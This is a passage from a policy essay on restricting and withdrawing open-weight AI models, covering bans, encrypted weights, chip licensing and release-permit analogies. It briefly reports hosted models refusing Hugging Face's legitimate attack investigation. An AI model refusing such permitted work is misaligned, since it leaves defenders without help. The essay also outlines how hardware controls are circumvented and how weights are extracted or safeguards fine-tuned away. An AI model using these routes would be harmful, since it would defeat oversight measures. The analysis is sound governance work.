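Police would still have to find the file, which they might do when they seize a suspect's computer for another reason, or when they catch someone selling these tools and check the list of buyers. The offense is worth having even if police do not catch every holder. A private person has no innocent reason to keep such a tool, so a conviction does little harm to anyone else, and police can charge someone who has not yet made any images.

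A possession offense like this would suit K3 much less well. Moonshot made K3 for general use, and most people who run it are writing code. The offense would make thousands of them criminals, including some who don't know that a product they use contains K3. Legislators could instead punish possession with intent to commit a crime. That would cover someone who strips out K3's safeguards to attack a hospital, but prosecutors would need evidence of intent, which usually turns up after the attack.

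In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's models became popular in the United States, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that would ban importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China. The ban would start 180 days after the bill became law. Violators would face the penalties in export control law, which are up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a willful offense. Critics pointed out that downloading DeepSeek's weights might count as importing them.

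The bill is severe but leaves a large gap. It concerns importing, so a person who downloaded K3 before the deadline could apparently keep it and copy it for friends inside the country. Because the bill also sorts models by origin, importing a harmless Chinese translation model would be illegal, while a dangerous American open-weight model would be unaffected. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it does not pass by early January 2027.

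### Would a ban reach the right people?

The technology policy scholar Mark MacCarthy has argued that a ban would push dangerous models to the margins. This could happen even if some copies survived. If app stores, cloud companies and Hugging Face all drop a model, people have to look for it in obscure places, run it on their own hardware and do without technical support. Businesses will not use it, fewer people will work on improving it, and it will slowly fall behind. Governments treat counterfeit medicines and stolen data in much the same way, and few people think those laws are pointless because some trade continues.

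Opponents reply that a ban stops only lawful users. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argued that banning Chinese models in the United States would not reduce the threat of cyberattacks, since the rest of the world could still get them. American defenders would also lose a useful tool. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in with leading hosted models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company turned to GLM 5.2, which could analyze the attack log in hours instead of days. Running it on its own hardware also kept sensitive data in house. Uren, who opposes an outright ban, takes this as evidence that open-weight models fill a gap left by American developers.

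The hardware figures partly support MacCarthy's side. A ban on WizardLM-2 would have done little to marginalize it, because people could copy and run it cheaply. Running K3 at full speed takes a small data center, and people who own or rent one are easier to find and usually have something to lose. But this advantage may not last. Developers regularly get the abilities of last year's large model into a smaller one, and the UK's AI Security Institute found in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones.

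If only the United States bans K3, an attacker in another country can still download it, rent chips there and attack a hospital in Ohio, and the ban will have affected only the hospital's defenders. The argument for marginalizing a model is therefore much stronger if the main hosting countries act together. China would have to be among them, but in October it was drafting export controls that exempt models already published.

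Neither side has much evidence about the users who do serious harm. Police and incident investigators could supply it by recording, for each attack involving an open-weight model, whether the attacker used a mainstream host, rented machines or their own hardware. A ban or a licensing system for hosts would inconvenience many attackers if most of them used mainstream hosts. If most were already using their own machines or a foreign service, the opponents are right and the burden would fall almost entirely on lawful users.

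If several large hosts dropped one model and kept another of similar ability, researchers could study the effects of the ban. They could compare how often each model turned up in attacks over the following year, and how many legitimate businesses had moved to something else. Fewer attacks with the banned model would not be enough to show that MacCarthy is right, because attackers might have switched to the other one. The total number of attacks would also have to fall, or grow more slowly than in countries where nothing changed. Even then, researchers would learn little from attack counts about the rare, capable group that a ban is least likely to deter.

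## Weights that run only on approved hardware

Hosts can delete a model and cloud companies can refuse to run it, but a saved copy still works on any suitable machine. A developer could prevent this by releasing its weights only in encrypted form. Anyone could copy the file, but it would run only on a machine that had the key. If keys expired, whoever issued them could withdraw the model by not issuing new ones. Companies already sell much of this technology to protect trade secrets, and some researchers want governments to use it too.

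### Keys that expire

The scheme uses confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets a program use data that the computer's owner cannot read. For example, a bank that is not allowed to send customers' records outside might want to run a developer's model on its own servers. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the bank the file. At this stage, neither the bank nor anyone who steals the file can use the weights.

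The bank starts its machine in a protected mode. As the software loads, the hardware hashes it and signs a report of the hash. Nvidia says each of its recent AI chips signs with a private key, which the company fuses into the chip during manufacture and which no software can read. Producing and checking such reports is called remote attestation.

The report goes to a key server operated by the developer or a company it trusts. The server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches approved software. According to Nvidia, the server releases the decryption key into the machine's protected memory only if both checks pass. The machine decrypts the weights there and runs the model, and the bank sees only the answers. If the bank has altered the software to save the weights to a disk, the hash won't match and the server won't send the key.

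To withdraw the model, the developer refuses to issue the next key. This works only if the machine no longer has the last one, so the approved software has to erase each key after a set time, say a week, and request another. Sending the machine a signal to stop would be less reliable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block the signal.

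With weekly keys, a withdrawn model could run for up to seven more days. Hourly keys would shorten that to an hour, but a two-hour network failure would stop the bank's model. The key server's records would give a regulator a list of the machines running the model, which it never has for a published model.

### What companies sell in 2026

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as generations of AI chips that support confidential computing. The company also publishes a guide to running proprietary models on customers' own servers, which it last updated in June 2026. Fortanix (2026), a security company, sells software for managing the encryption keys. These products are meant to prevent theft, but they could also let a developer that controls the keys cut off a customer.

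The protection used to slow models down a lot, and it still can. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same eight-chip machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured models slowed by about 1 to 3 percent, but some common software slowed by 30 to 40 percent. Training slowed by 10 to 13 percent.

The chips calculated as fast as before. The delay came from encrypting everything that passed between the main processor and the AI chips, or from one AI chip to another. Sending one command to a chip took 15.7 microseconds instead of about 3.5. A test program that sent about 181 commands for each step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. When the program recorded all the commands and sent them as one batch, the protection made each step only 4 percent longer.

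Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may benefit from a low figure, but others have found similar results. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown below 7 percent for a model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. Speed is therefore a weak objection to the scheme for models that fit in one machine, but the largest may not fit. Asad and Grunseid tested eight chips with about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory in total, slightly less than the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights, and did not measure traffic between machines.

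### How the protection fails

Asad and Grunseid measured the protection's overhead and assumed it was secure. Sources disagree somewhat about how much of the hardware it covers. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100, a Hopper chip, encrypts neither its own memory nor its links to other chips, and expected the Blackwell generation to encrypt both. Blackwell does encrypt the links, but according to *CloakLM* (2026), it still holds the weights in memory unencrypted because decrypting them at each use would be too slow. The chip controls which programs may read that memory, so an attacker who got past this control could copy the weights in readable form.

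Academic researchers have repeatedly broken the secure modes of Intel and AMD processors since 2018. Some used software that picked up traces left by the protected program. Others attached inexpensive equipment to the wiring between processor and memory, and in some cases recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass as a secure one, so that the key server sends it the decryption key. Manufacturers usually fix the software flaws, but they make few promises about attackers who can open the case. A cloud company can reduce this risk by keeping strangers away from its machines, but a customer running a model on its own site can always open the case.

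One readable copy of the weights defeats the scheme, because it runs on any suitable hardware without a key. If 1,000 customers each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of extracting the weights, or of letting a thief do so, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. At 0.01 percent each, it is still almost 10 percent. After a successful extraction, the model is as hard to withdraw as one whose developer published the weights. Customers could also distill the model without breaking the protection, as they can with a hosted model.

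Encryption would still have prevented some past leaks. The employee who leaked Mistral's model in 2024 worked for a customer that had a usable copy. If that copy had been encrypted, the employee would have had to break a secure processor first, which is much more difficult than uploading a file. Meta's approved researchers are a harder case, because many of them wanted to examine and change LLaMA's weights, and an encrypted copy would have limited what they could study.

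### Licensing the chip instead

A government could also require a renewable license for the chip itself. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simple version called offline licensing. The regulator issues a small signed file that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip checks the signature and confirms that the license's number is higher than that of any license it has used before, so it can't use the same license twice. It then counts down the allowed cycles as it works and stops at zero. Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in a little under seven days.

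The regulator could stop a company from using its chips by not sending more licenses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version in which the chip would slow down instead of stopping. Petrie thought that manufacturers might add offline licensing to some existing chips through a software update, but he listed ways to get around it. Owners could save up licenses before a shutdown, and a thief who got the regulator's signing key could issue licenses to anyone. People could also tamper with the chips, though Petrie thought this would be hard to do reliably to thousands of them. That difficulty is a better protection against training a new model than against running an existing one, which can take far fewer chips. Moonshot recommends only 64 for K3.

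| | Encrypted weights | Licensed chips |
|---|---|---|
| What the permission covers | One model | One chip, whatever it runs |
| What stops when the issuer refuses to renew | The model, on machines whose keys run out | All work on that chip |
| Effect on weights already published | None | Stops them only on chips that need a license |
| Main way around it | Extracting one readable copy | Using older chips or tampering with new ones |

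To withdraw K3 with chip licenses alone, a regulator would have to find out who was running it and then stop everything else those people did on the same chips.

In a 2025 report for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Petrie and colleagues proposed a more selective design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data and instructions going in and out. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip. The second processor could enforce rules, such as allowing any model trained on the chip with more than a certain amount of computation to leave only in encrypted form, for use on other approved devices. It could also require a current license for particular kinds of work.

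Together, these rules would tie a model to hardware that an authority can switch off, which is about as close as a model could come to a reactor. They would do much less about K3, whose weights Moonshot published without encryption. To block K3, the second processor would have to recognize it even after people had compressed or retrained it, which hosts already find difficult. Otherwise the chip would have to refuse every unapproved model, which would make it useless for most research.

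Petrie and colleagues also worried about giving the license issuer too much power. They suggested that a chip with an expired license could still do a basic set of permitted work, which might include running particular models that authorities had signed as safe. Nobody could reliably cancel such a permission later, which Petrie and colleagues acknowledge is a risk because people may discover how dangerous a model is only long after its release. A chip also cannot detect whether someone is looking for flaws in a program to repair them or to exploit them, because the computation is the same.

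FlexHEG is still a proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) called the devices "conceptual" and suggested pursuing simpler measures, such as offline licensing, in parallel.

### Checking where chips are

Governments and manufacturers have made the most progress on a more modest measure, checking a chip's location. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. She interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who, with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had compared five ways of locating chips. They judged only two good enough, physical inspections and timed signals. Timed signals were more cost-effective but had serious limitations.

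In the second method, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. But someone who had extracted the chip's signing key could have another device answer from a permitted place.

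The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips, by timed signals or other means such as inspections. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export license. The act does not include that requirement, and according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. A House committee passed a version in March 2026, and in mid-November negotiators were considering it for the annual defense bill, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

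The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported Foster's account that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that "of course" the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips.

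These checks could help a regulator find a smuggled chip, but they don't show which model the chip is running and can't stop that model from running. They do require each chip to prove its identity, which a licensing scheme would also need.

### Who holds the switch

A company running an encrypted model on its own servers depends on whoever issues the keys. If Anthropic had supplied Fable 5 to a French bank in this form, the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 would presumably have covered the keys, and the bank would have lost the model when its last key expired. Keeping the servers in Paris would have protected the bank's data but not its access to the model. The scheme appeals to regulators for this reason, but it would drive away customers who want a model nobody else can turn off.

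Several governments could share control of the licenses. Petrie and colleagues mention designs that need one government's signature to renew a license, and others that need signatures from a majority or all of them. With licenses that expire, requiring more signatures makes a shutdown easier, because a few governments can block the renewal. If five governments can sign and any two signatures renew a license, four governments must refuse before the chip stops. If renewal takes four signatures, two refusals are enough. The two-signature design protects users much better against a shutdown, but it would also let two friendly governments keep a dangerous model running.

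### Hardware controls instead of bans

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that governments should use approved hardware instead of relying on bans. He points out that only 30 countries have public cloud data centers with AI chips. Elsewhere, smaller open-weight models may be the only ones that organizations can run and adapt themselves. He expects a ban to push users toward smuggled chips, foreign services and unsupervised private copies.

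Much of this is plausible, but his evidence is indirect. He cites a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither shows what people do when a government bans an open-weight model, since the first concerns chips and the second public chatbots. Smuggling is also a problem for his plan, which depends on keeping track of chips.

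Gomes would start with three rules. Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computation. The most capable models would run only on verified machines, so that nobody could make extra copies. Hardware under the scheme would have to prove regularly that it was complying, and would lose some abilities if it failed. Machines without an internet connection could use licenses that officials renew in person.

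The second rule would matter most for withdrawal, but it fits badly with the rest of his argument. Gomes defines an open-weight model partly by whether people can run it without ongoing dependence on a central provider, and tying a model to verified machines creates that dependence. He also says his rules would not restrict how people deploy models, but this one would. The techniques he cites for preventing extra copies come from prototypes built on general-purpose processors, which are far too slow for the largest models.

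The first rule would miss one of the dangers that concern him. He cites research in which training a model on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, undid its safeguards. A run that small would fall far below any practical threshold, so no chip would record it.

Gomes accepts that older chips would remain outside the scheme for years. He compares this to the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, where governments set stricter standards for new production and tolerated a long transition. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and all new ones needed licenses, unlicensed chips would make up only an eighth of the stock after three years. But nearly all of those chips would still exist, and they would be plenty for running models that are already published.

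To guard against abuse, he wants several parties to approve any shutdown, public logs that nobody can secretly alter, rules that lapse unless governments renew them, and a formal role for civil society groups. He also concedes that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from models with extreme capabilities.

Competition from unencrypted models may be the harder problem. An organization that can download K3 and keep it has little reason to accept an encrypted model of similar ability that somebody else can turn off. Developers could probably attract users to an encrypted model only if it were clearly better than any unencrypted one. Otherwise governments would have to stop developers from publishing unencrypted weights, which is the kind of restriction Gomes wanted to avoid.

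## Deciding once: what irreversibility adds to a release decision

A developer that hosts a model can still publish the weights later, but once it publishes them, neither the developer nor a regulator can undo the release. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores this difference. It adds up the expected gains and losses of each choice and picks the best total, as if everyone had to decide today and would never learn anything more. Economists worked out a correction in the 1970s during debates about forests.

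### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that a planner might permanently develop before knowing what it was worth undeveloped. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more should count an extra benefit from leaving the land alone for now. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

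The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses a forest to show where the extra benefit comes from. Left standing, the forest is worth 320 over two periods if it turns out to hold something valuable, such as useful genes, and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it in the second period brings the total to 140 either way. Someone who waits until then to decide will know which kind of forest they have, so they get 320 or 140 instead of the 320 or 60 they would get by committing today to preserve it forever. Economists call the value of that knowledge the quasi-option value.

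A project can therefore have a positive expected value and still be worth postponing. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives the exact rule. The planner should go ahead now only if the project's net value exceeds the value of what they would learn by waiting plus the value of being able to do the project later even if they learned nothing.

Economists have disputed whether the result still holds when an investor can choose how much to invest. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it usually does. The dispute hardly matters for model weights, because a developer either publishes a given file or doesn't, and the original result covers all-or-nothing choices.

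### A worked example

Suppose that publishing a model brings society a benefit of B = 10 in each of two periods. With probability p the model proves dangerous, in which case the published copies do L = 100 of harm in the second period. Publishing now is worth 2B − pL, or 20 − 100p. Never releasing the model is worth nothing, so publishing is the better of these two choices when p is below 0.20.

The developer could also host the model first. Hosting brings a smaller benefit, h = 6, because some people can't use a model that runs on someone else's servers. If the model is dangerous, the hosting period reveals this with probability q, and the developer withdraws it for good. Otherwise the developer publishes it in the second period. This plan is worth

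h + (1 − pq)B − p(1 − q)L

Publishing now beats it only when B − h is greater than pq(L − B). The left side is the cost of the delay, which is 4. On the right, pq is the chance that hosting catches a danger, and L − B is what the catch saves: 100 of harm, less the 10 of benefit that the developer gives up by withdrawing the model. Publishing now is therefore the better choice only up to

p = (B − h) / (q(L − B))

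If hosting always reveals a danger (q = 1), the limit is 4/90, or 0.044. If it does so half the time (q = 0.5), the limit is 0.089.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Host first, if hosting reveals every danger | Host first, if hosting reveals half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| 5% | 15 | 15.5 | 13.25 |
| 10% | 10 | 15 | 10.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 14 | 5 |

At a 10 percent chance of danger, publishing now has an expected value of 10, compared with 15 for hosting first. A regulator that asked only whether a release would do more good than harm would tolerate 4.5 times as much risk as one that also asked whether to wait. The highest risk at which publishing now is better than hosting first falls quickly as the possible harm grows, reaching 0.4 percent when L = 1,000.

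The example favors hosting in one respect, since it assumes that a dangerous model does no harm while its developer controls it. It favors publishing too much in another. If hosting reveals only half of all dangers and p is 10 percent, a clean first period lowers the chance of danger only to 5.3 percent. Publishing then is worth 4.7, while hosting for another period is worth 6. A developer that can keep hosting should do so whenever the remaining chance of danger is above 4 percent. Having that option lowers the limit for publishing immediately from 0.089 to 0.082.

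### When waiting teaches nothing

If q is zero, hosting first and then publishing regardless loses 4 and gains nothing. More generally, the OECD says delay is useless if it can't resolve the ignorance. The developer should then choose at once between publishing and hosting for good. Hosting for good is worth 12 over the two periods, and publishing is better only if p is below 0.08.

Hosting may well teach less than developers hope. It shows what people do with a model whose safeguards are on, and not what they would do after retraining it at home. The developer has to find that out for itself. OpenAI did some of this work before it published its gpt-oss models in 2025, by testing versions that it had retrained to behave badly, according to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

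The length of the wait matters too. Commey compared five releases. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 weights 264 days after announcing the model, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's after 11 days. The other three models' weights came out on the day of the announcement. If a danger takes a year on average to come to light, and is equally likely to surface on any day if it hasn't already, about half of all dangers would surface during a 264-day wait and 3 percent during an 11-day wait. Moonshot's delay barely inconvenienced users, but it was too short for anyone to have learned much from it.

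Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Hosting a model eases the dilemma because people get much of the model's benefit while evidence comes in, and the developer can still decide whether to release the weights.

### Adopting a technology gradually

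*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. If the technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster will happen, but it becomes less likely with each year that passes without one.

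The best policy in this model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. In the numerical example, half the sectors that adopt the technology cannot switch back. The chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and if there is one, it arrives after 20 years on average. Twenty years without a disaster would lower that chance to about 8 percent. Under the best policy, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

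A better technology should spread more slowly if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Also, when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little by comparison. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

Companies left to themselves adopt risky technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that vary by sector, or a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a good record. A government could apply such a rule to a hosted model by letting some customers use it before others. If the weights were published, it could still forbid banks or power companies to use the model, and they would probably comply. But a disaster might come from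 people outside any regulated sector, who would have had the weights since their release.

The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations from an economic model that assumes people learn about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. That assumption may be wrong for AI. If people learn mainly from use, slow adoption also slows learning, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this could justify early experiments. Hosting an AI model is one such experiment, and the developer can end it.

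### How far open models trail hosted ones

Keeping a model's weights private keeps its abilities from downloaders only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model, which takes a few months in late 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in its evaluations during the first nine months of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar figure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, and Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind. An Epoch AI estimate from 2024, cited by Özcan and colleagues,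 was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring every generation of models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is specific to its era. The strongest models are also not public. OpenAI traced the July attack on Hugging Face mainly to a research model it had never released.

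A short gap between hosted and open models limits what a developer achieves by withholding a model, but it also gives regulators an early warning. If a hosted model shows a dangerous ability in January, people will probably be able to download a model with a similar ability by the summer. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, advised the government to measure this lag and to treat leading hosted models as indicators of what open ones will soon do. In the worked example, this raises q without delaying the open-weight developer, because some of the testing has already happened on someone else's model.

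### What one more open model adds

The relevant harm in a release decision is the harm the release would add, which researchers call its marginal risk. The NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from similar hosted models, from other technology such as search engines, and from open-weight models already available. In 2024 the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

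Suppose a comparable model is already public, so publishing another adds only 20 of harm instead of 100. If B and h are unchanged and hosting reveals every danger, publishing immediately is better up to p = 0.40. But people who already have a comparable model also gain less from a new one. If B, h and L all shrink to a fifth of their original size, the limit returns to 0.044. Other open models strengthen the case for publishing only if they reduce the added harm by a larger proportion than the added benefit.

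The comparison can also go wrong when several developers make it at once. If two companies have equally dangerous models and each expects the other to publish, each can truthfully say that its own release would add no danger. Both then publish, although neither model needed to become public. The NTIA avoids this by counting only models already released. A national regulator can't always do the same, because it may have good reason to expect a foreign release it can't stop.

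Comparing each new model only with existing ones can also miss risk that builds up in small steps. The NTIA asks whether future models would be "substantially" riskier than existing ones. If each release is 5 percent riskier than the last, none is substantially riskier than the one before it, but the fifteenth is about twice as risky as the first.

It also matters who gains from publication. A state agency can steal a model, distill it or use a foreign one, while a small hospital's security team probably can't. Commey treats the time each actor takes to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model as random. At his illustrative rates, a sophisticated attacker has a 61 percent chance of finding one within a year, and a defender has a 50 percent chance. Publishing the model would therefore help defenders slightly more often than these attackers. But casual criminals have almost no substitutes,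 so publication gives them nearly its full benefit.

Commey ran 2,048 combinations of inputs through the model. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, giving defenders a head start before publishing in 31.3 percent, permanent hosting in 18.3 percent, and publishing with minimal safeguards in the rest. These shares mostly reflect the ranges he chose. When he narrowed or widened the ranges, the share for permanent hosting ranged from 7.7 to 32.3 percent. His model also leaves out the value of waiting described by Arrow, Fisher and Henry. It applies a fixed penalty to an open release for being irreversible, but the developer never learns anything about the danger.

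### Whether the harm fades

A published model gets cheaper to run every year, so more people can afford to misuse it. The AI Security Institute estimated in July that a simulated hacking run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the price RAND cited for a leading model in 2024, just under half a cent per thousand tokens, the same number of tokens would have cost nearly $500. The figures are not strictly comparable, since long runs probably earn discounts on text that the model rereads, but the price has still fallen a great deal.

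The largest models will probably become affordable in the same way. Running Kimi K3 on the recommended hardware now costs around $115,000 a month. If that cost halved every year, it would be about $14,000 a month in three years.

Meanwhile, defenders fix the flaws that an old model can find, and people learn to recognize its scams. Suppose that each year, falling costs let 50 percent more people misuse a model, while better defenses cut the damage each of them does by 40 percent. Harm then shrinks by a tenth each year (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), and the total over all years is ten times the first year's harm. If defenses cut the damage by only 20 percent, harm grows by a fifth each year.

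Nobody has measured which of these is closer to the truth. There is some reason for optimism about hacking. According to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, security researchers told NPR that companies using the best hosted models to find and patch flaws may keep an edge over attackers using open ones. But a patch protects people only after they install it. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that reports flaws found with AI to the people who can fix them, but it published no figures on how quickly they fix them.

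Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender who gets a model early will be protected in time:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the head start in years. At his illustrative rates, protection takes about five months on average and a substitute about a year. A four-month head start, roughly the present gap between open and hosted models, then gives the defender an even chance. A one-year head start raises it to 70 percent. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start gives the defender only an 11 percent chance.

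Harms outside computer security may not fade at all. Software companies can send a patch to every customer overnight, but nobody can distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen that quickly. Nothing protects a person shown in one fake sexual image from appearing in another. Old models also stay in use for a long time, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 has.

### The benefits of a copy nobody can switch off

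A published model is both useful and dangerous because people can keep and run their own copies. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and a researcher can study its internals. After the Commerce Department's order cut off Claude Fable 5 overnight, customers had another reason to want a model that no government or supplier could take away. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones with no signal, where a hosted model would not work.

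Open weights can also help with safety, as when Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model to investigate the July attack. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, an essay by someone mainly worried about AI takeover, argues that open models can lower that risk by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do. On this view, even a model that helps some people build weapons has benefits to weigh against the harm.

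In the worked example, the difference between B and h captures all of this. If a hosted model is worth 8 instead of 6, publishing immediately is better only up to p = 0.022, assuming that every danger shows up during hosting. If hosting is worth only 2, because most users need their own copy, the limit is 0.089. For a cassava model, p is practically zero, and the developer should publish at once. Waiting is worthwhile only for models that could plausibly do enormous harm, and very few models on Hugging Face could.

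Delay can have permanent effects too. The OECD notes that climate policy involves two irreversible losses, the money spent on controls and the warming that happens while governments wait. A startup that closes because it has no model it can run itself won't reopen when the weights come out a year later, and users who have switched to a foreign model may stay with it.

Developers are poorly placed to weigh these things for everyone else. Commey points out that a company selling access to a hosted model earns money from keeping the weights private, whether or not this makes anyone safer. A company that wants its model to become the standard gains from publishing the weights, while misuse harms other people. The first company is likely to overstate p, and the second to understate it.

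## Release permits and the duties that can continue after release

Developers gain or lose money from publishing a model's weights, so someone else probably has to make the decision or at least check it. Governments already regulate the release of living organisms this way. A released plant or insect breeds and spreads without anyone's help, so officials have to judge it before release. Some laws require a release permit, which a regulator decides on once. Others also require oversight for as long as the activity continues, and allow regulators to end it.

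### New Zealand's release approvals

Under New Zealand's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996*, anyone who wants to release a "new organism" needs approval from the Environmental Protection Authority (EPA). New organisms include genetically modified ones and species that were not in the country just before July 29, 1998. Releasing an organism means letting it move around the country with no restrictions except those in biosecurity and conservation law.

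After a full release approval, the act no longer covers the organism. Once the EPA approves a modified plant, any plant of the same kind with the same modification stops being a new organism, whoever owns it. Officials can then act against it mainly as a pest, so the EPA has to be strict before approving it. According to the Ministry for the Environment (2023), the agency must refuse an organism likely to cause any of several harms, such as significantly displacing a native species from its natural habitat.

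At first, officials could approve a release only without controls, according to an older policy paper from the Ministry for the Environment. Parliament added conditional release in 2003. The applicant proposes controls, as Environment Guide's *Conditional Release* describes, and the organism stays under the act. Anyone may later ask the EPA to reassess it. If significant new information has appeared, the agency can tighten the controls, loosen them or end the approval, according to Environment Guide's *Reassessment*. In a letter about this power, the EPA (2021) listed organisms in containment, conditionally released organisms, and certain medicines released with controls, but not fully released organisms.

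The power to reassess a release does not let officials recapture what was released. In 1997 officials refused to let farmers import a virus that kills rabbits, but farmers smuggled it in and spread it, and the government soon gave up trying to keep it out. As a result, a separate clause of the act exempts the virus from the general rule that organisms brought in illegally before July 1998 count as new.

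The act also allows a field test before release, in which the organism lives in conditions like those outside but the researchers must be able to retrieve or destroy it at the end. If the organism is genetically modified, the approval must require them to remove or destroy anything that could reproduce it. Hosting a model is fairly similar to a field test, since the developer can end the trial by switching the model off. Before approving containment, the EPA considers how likely the organism is to escape and what it would do if it did. An AI regulator could assess the theft of a hosted model's weights in the same way.

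New Zealand's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Bill*, a 2026 government bill, would simplify the move from conditional release to release without controls when an organism meets set criteria. That makes sense for organisms with a good record, but it would make less sense for a hosted model, because a good record with safeguards on is little evidence of what people will do after removing them.

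### Consents that expire in the European Union

In the European Union, permission to sell a genetically modified crop lasts at most ten years. During that time, the company must follow a monitoring plan and tell regulators about any new risk. To renew the permission, it must apply again and report what its monitoring has found. It must also give regulators a laboratory method for detecting the modification, so inspectors can identify the crop without relying on its label. A member state can provisionally ban the crop if new evidence suggests that it is dangerous.

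An expiry date puts the burden on the company, which must argue its case again when, for example, a ten-year consent runs out. If a permission has no time limit, a regulator that wants to revoke it must open a case and justify doing so. The effect of an expiry date is weaker in practice, because a consent can stay in force while officials consider a renewal. Monsanto applied in 2007 to renew its permission for MON 810, an insect-resistant maize. More than 15 years later, there was no final decision on cultivation, and Spanish farmers were still growing it.

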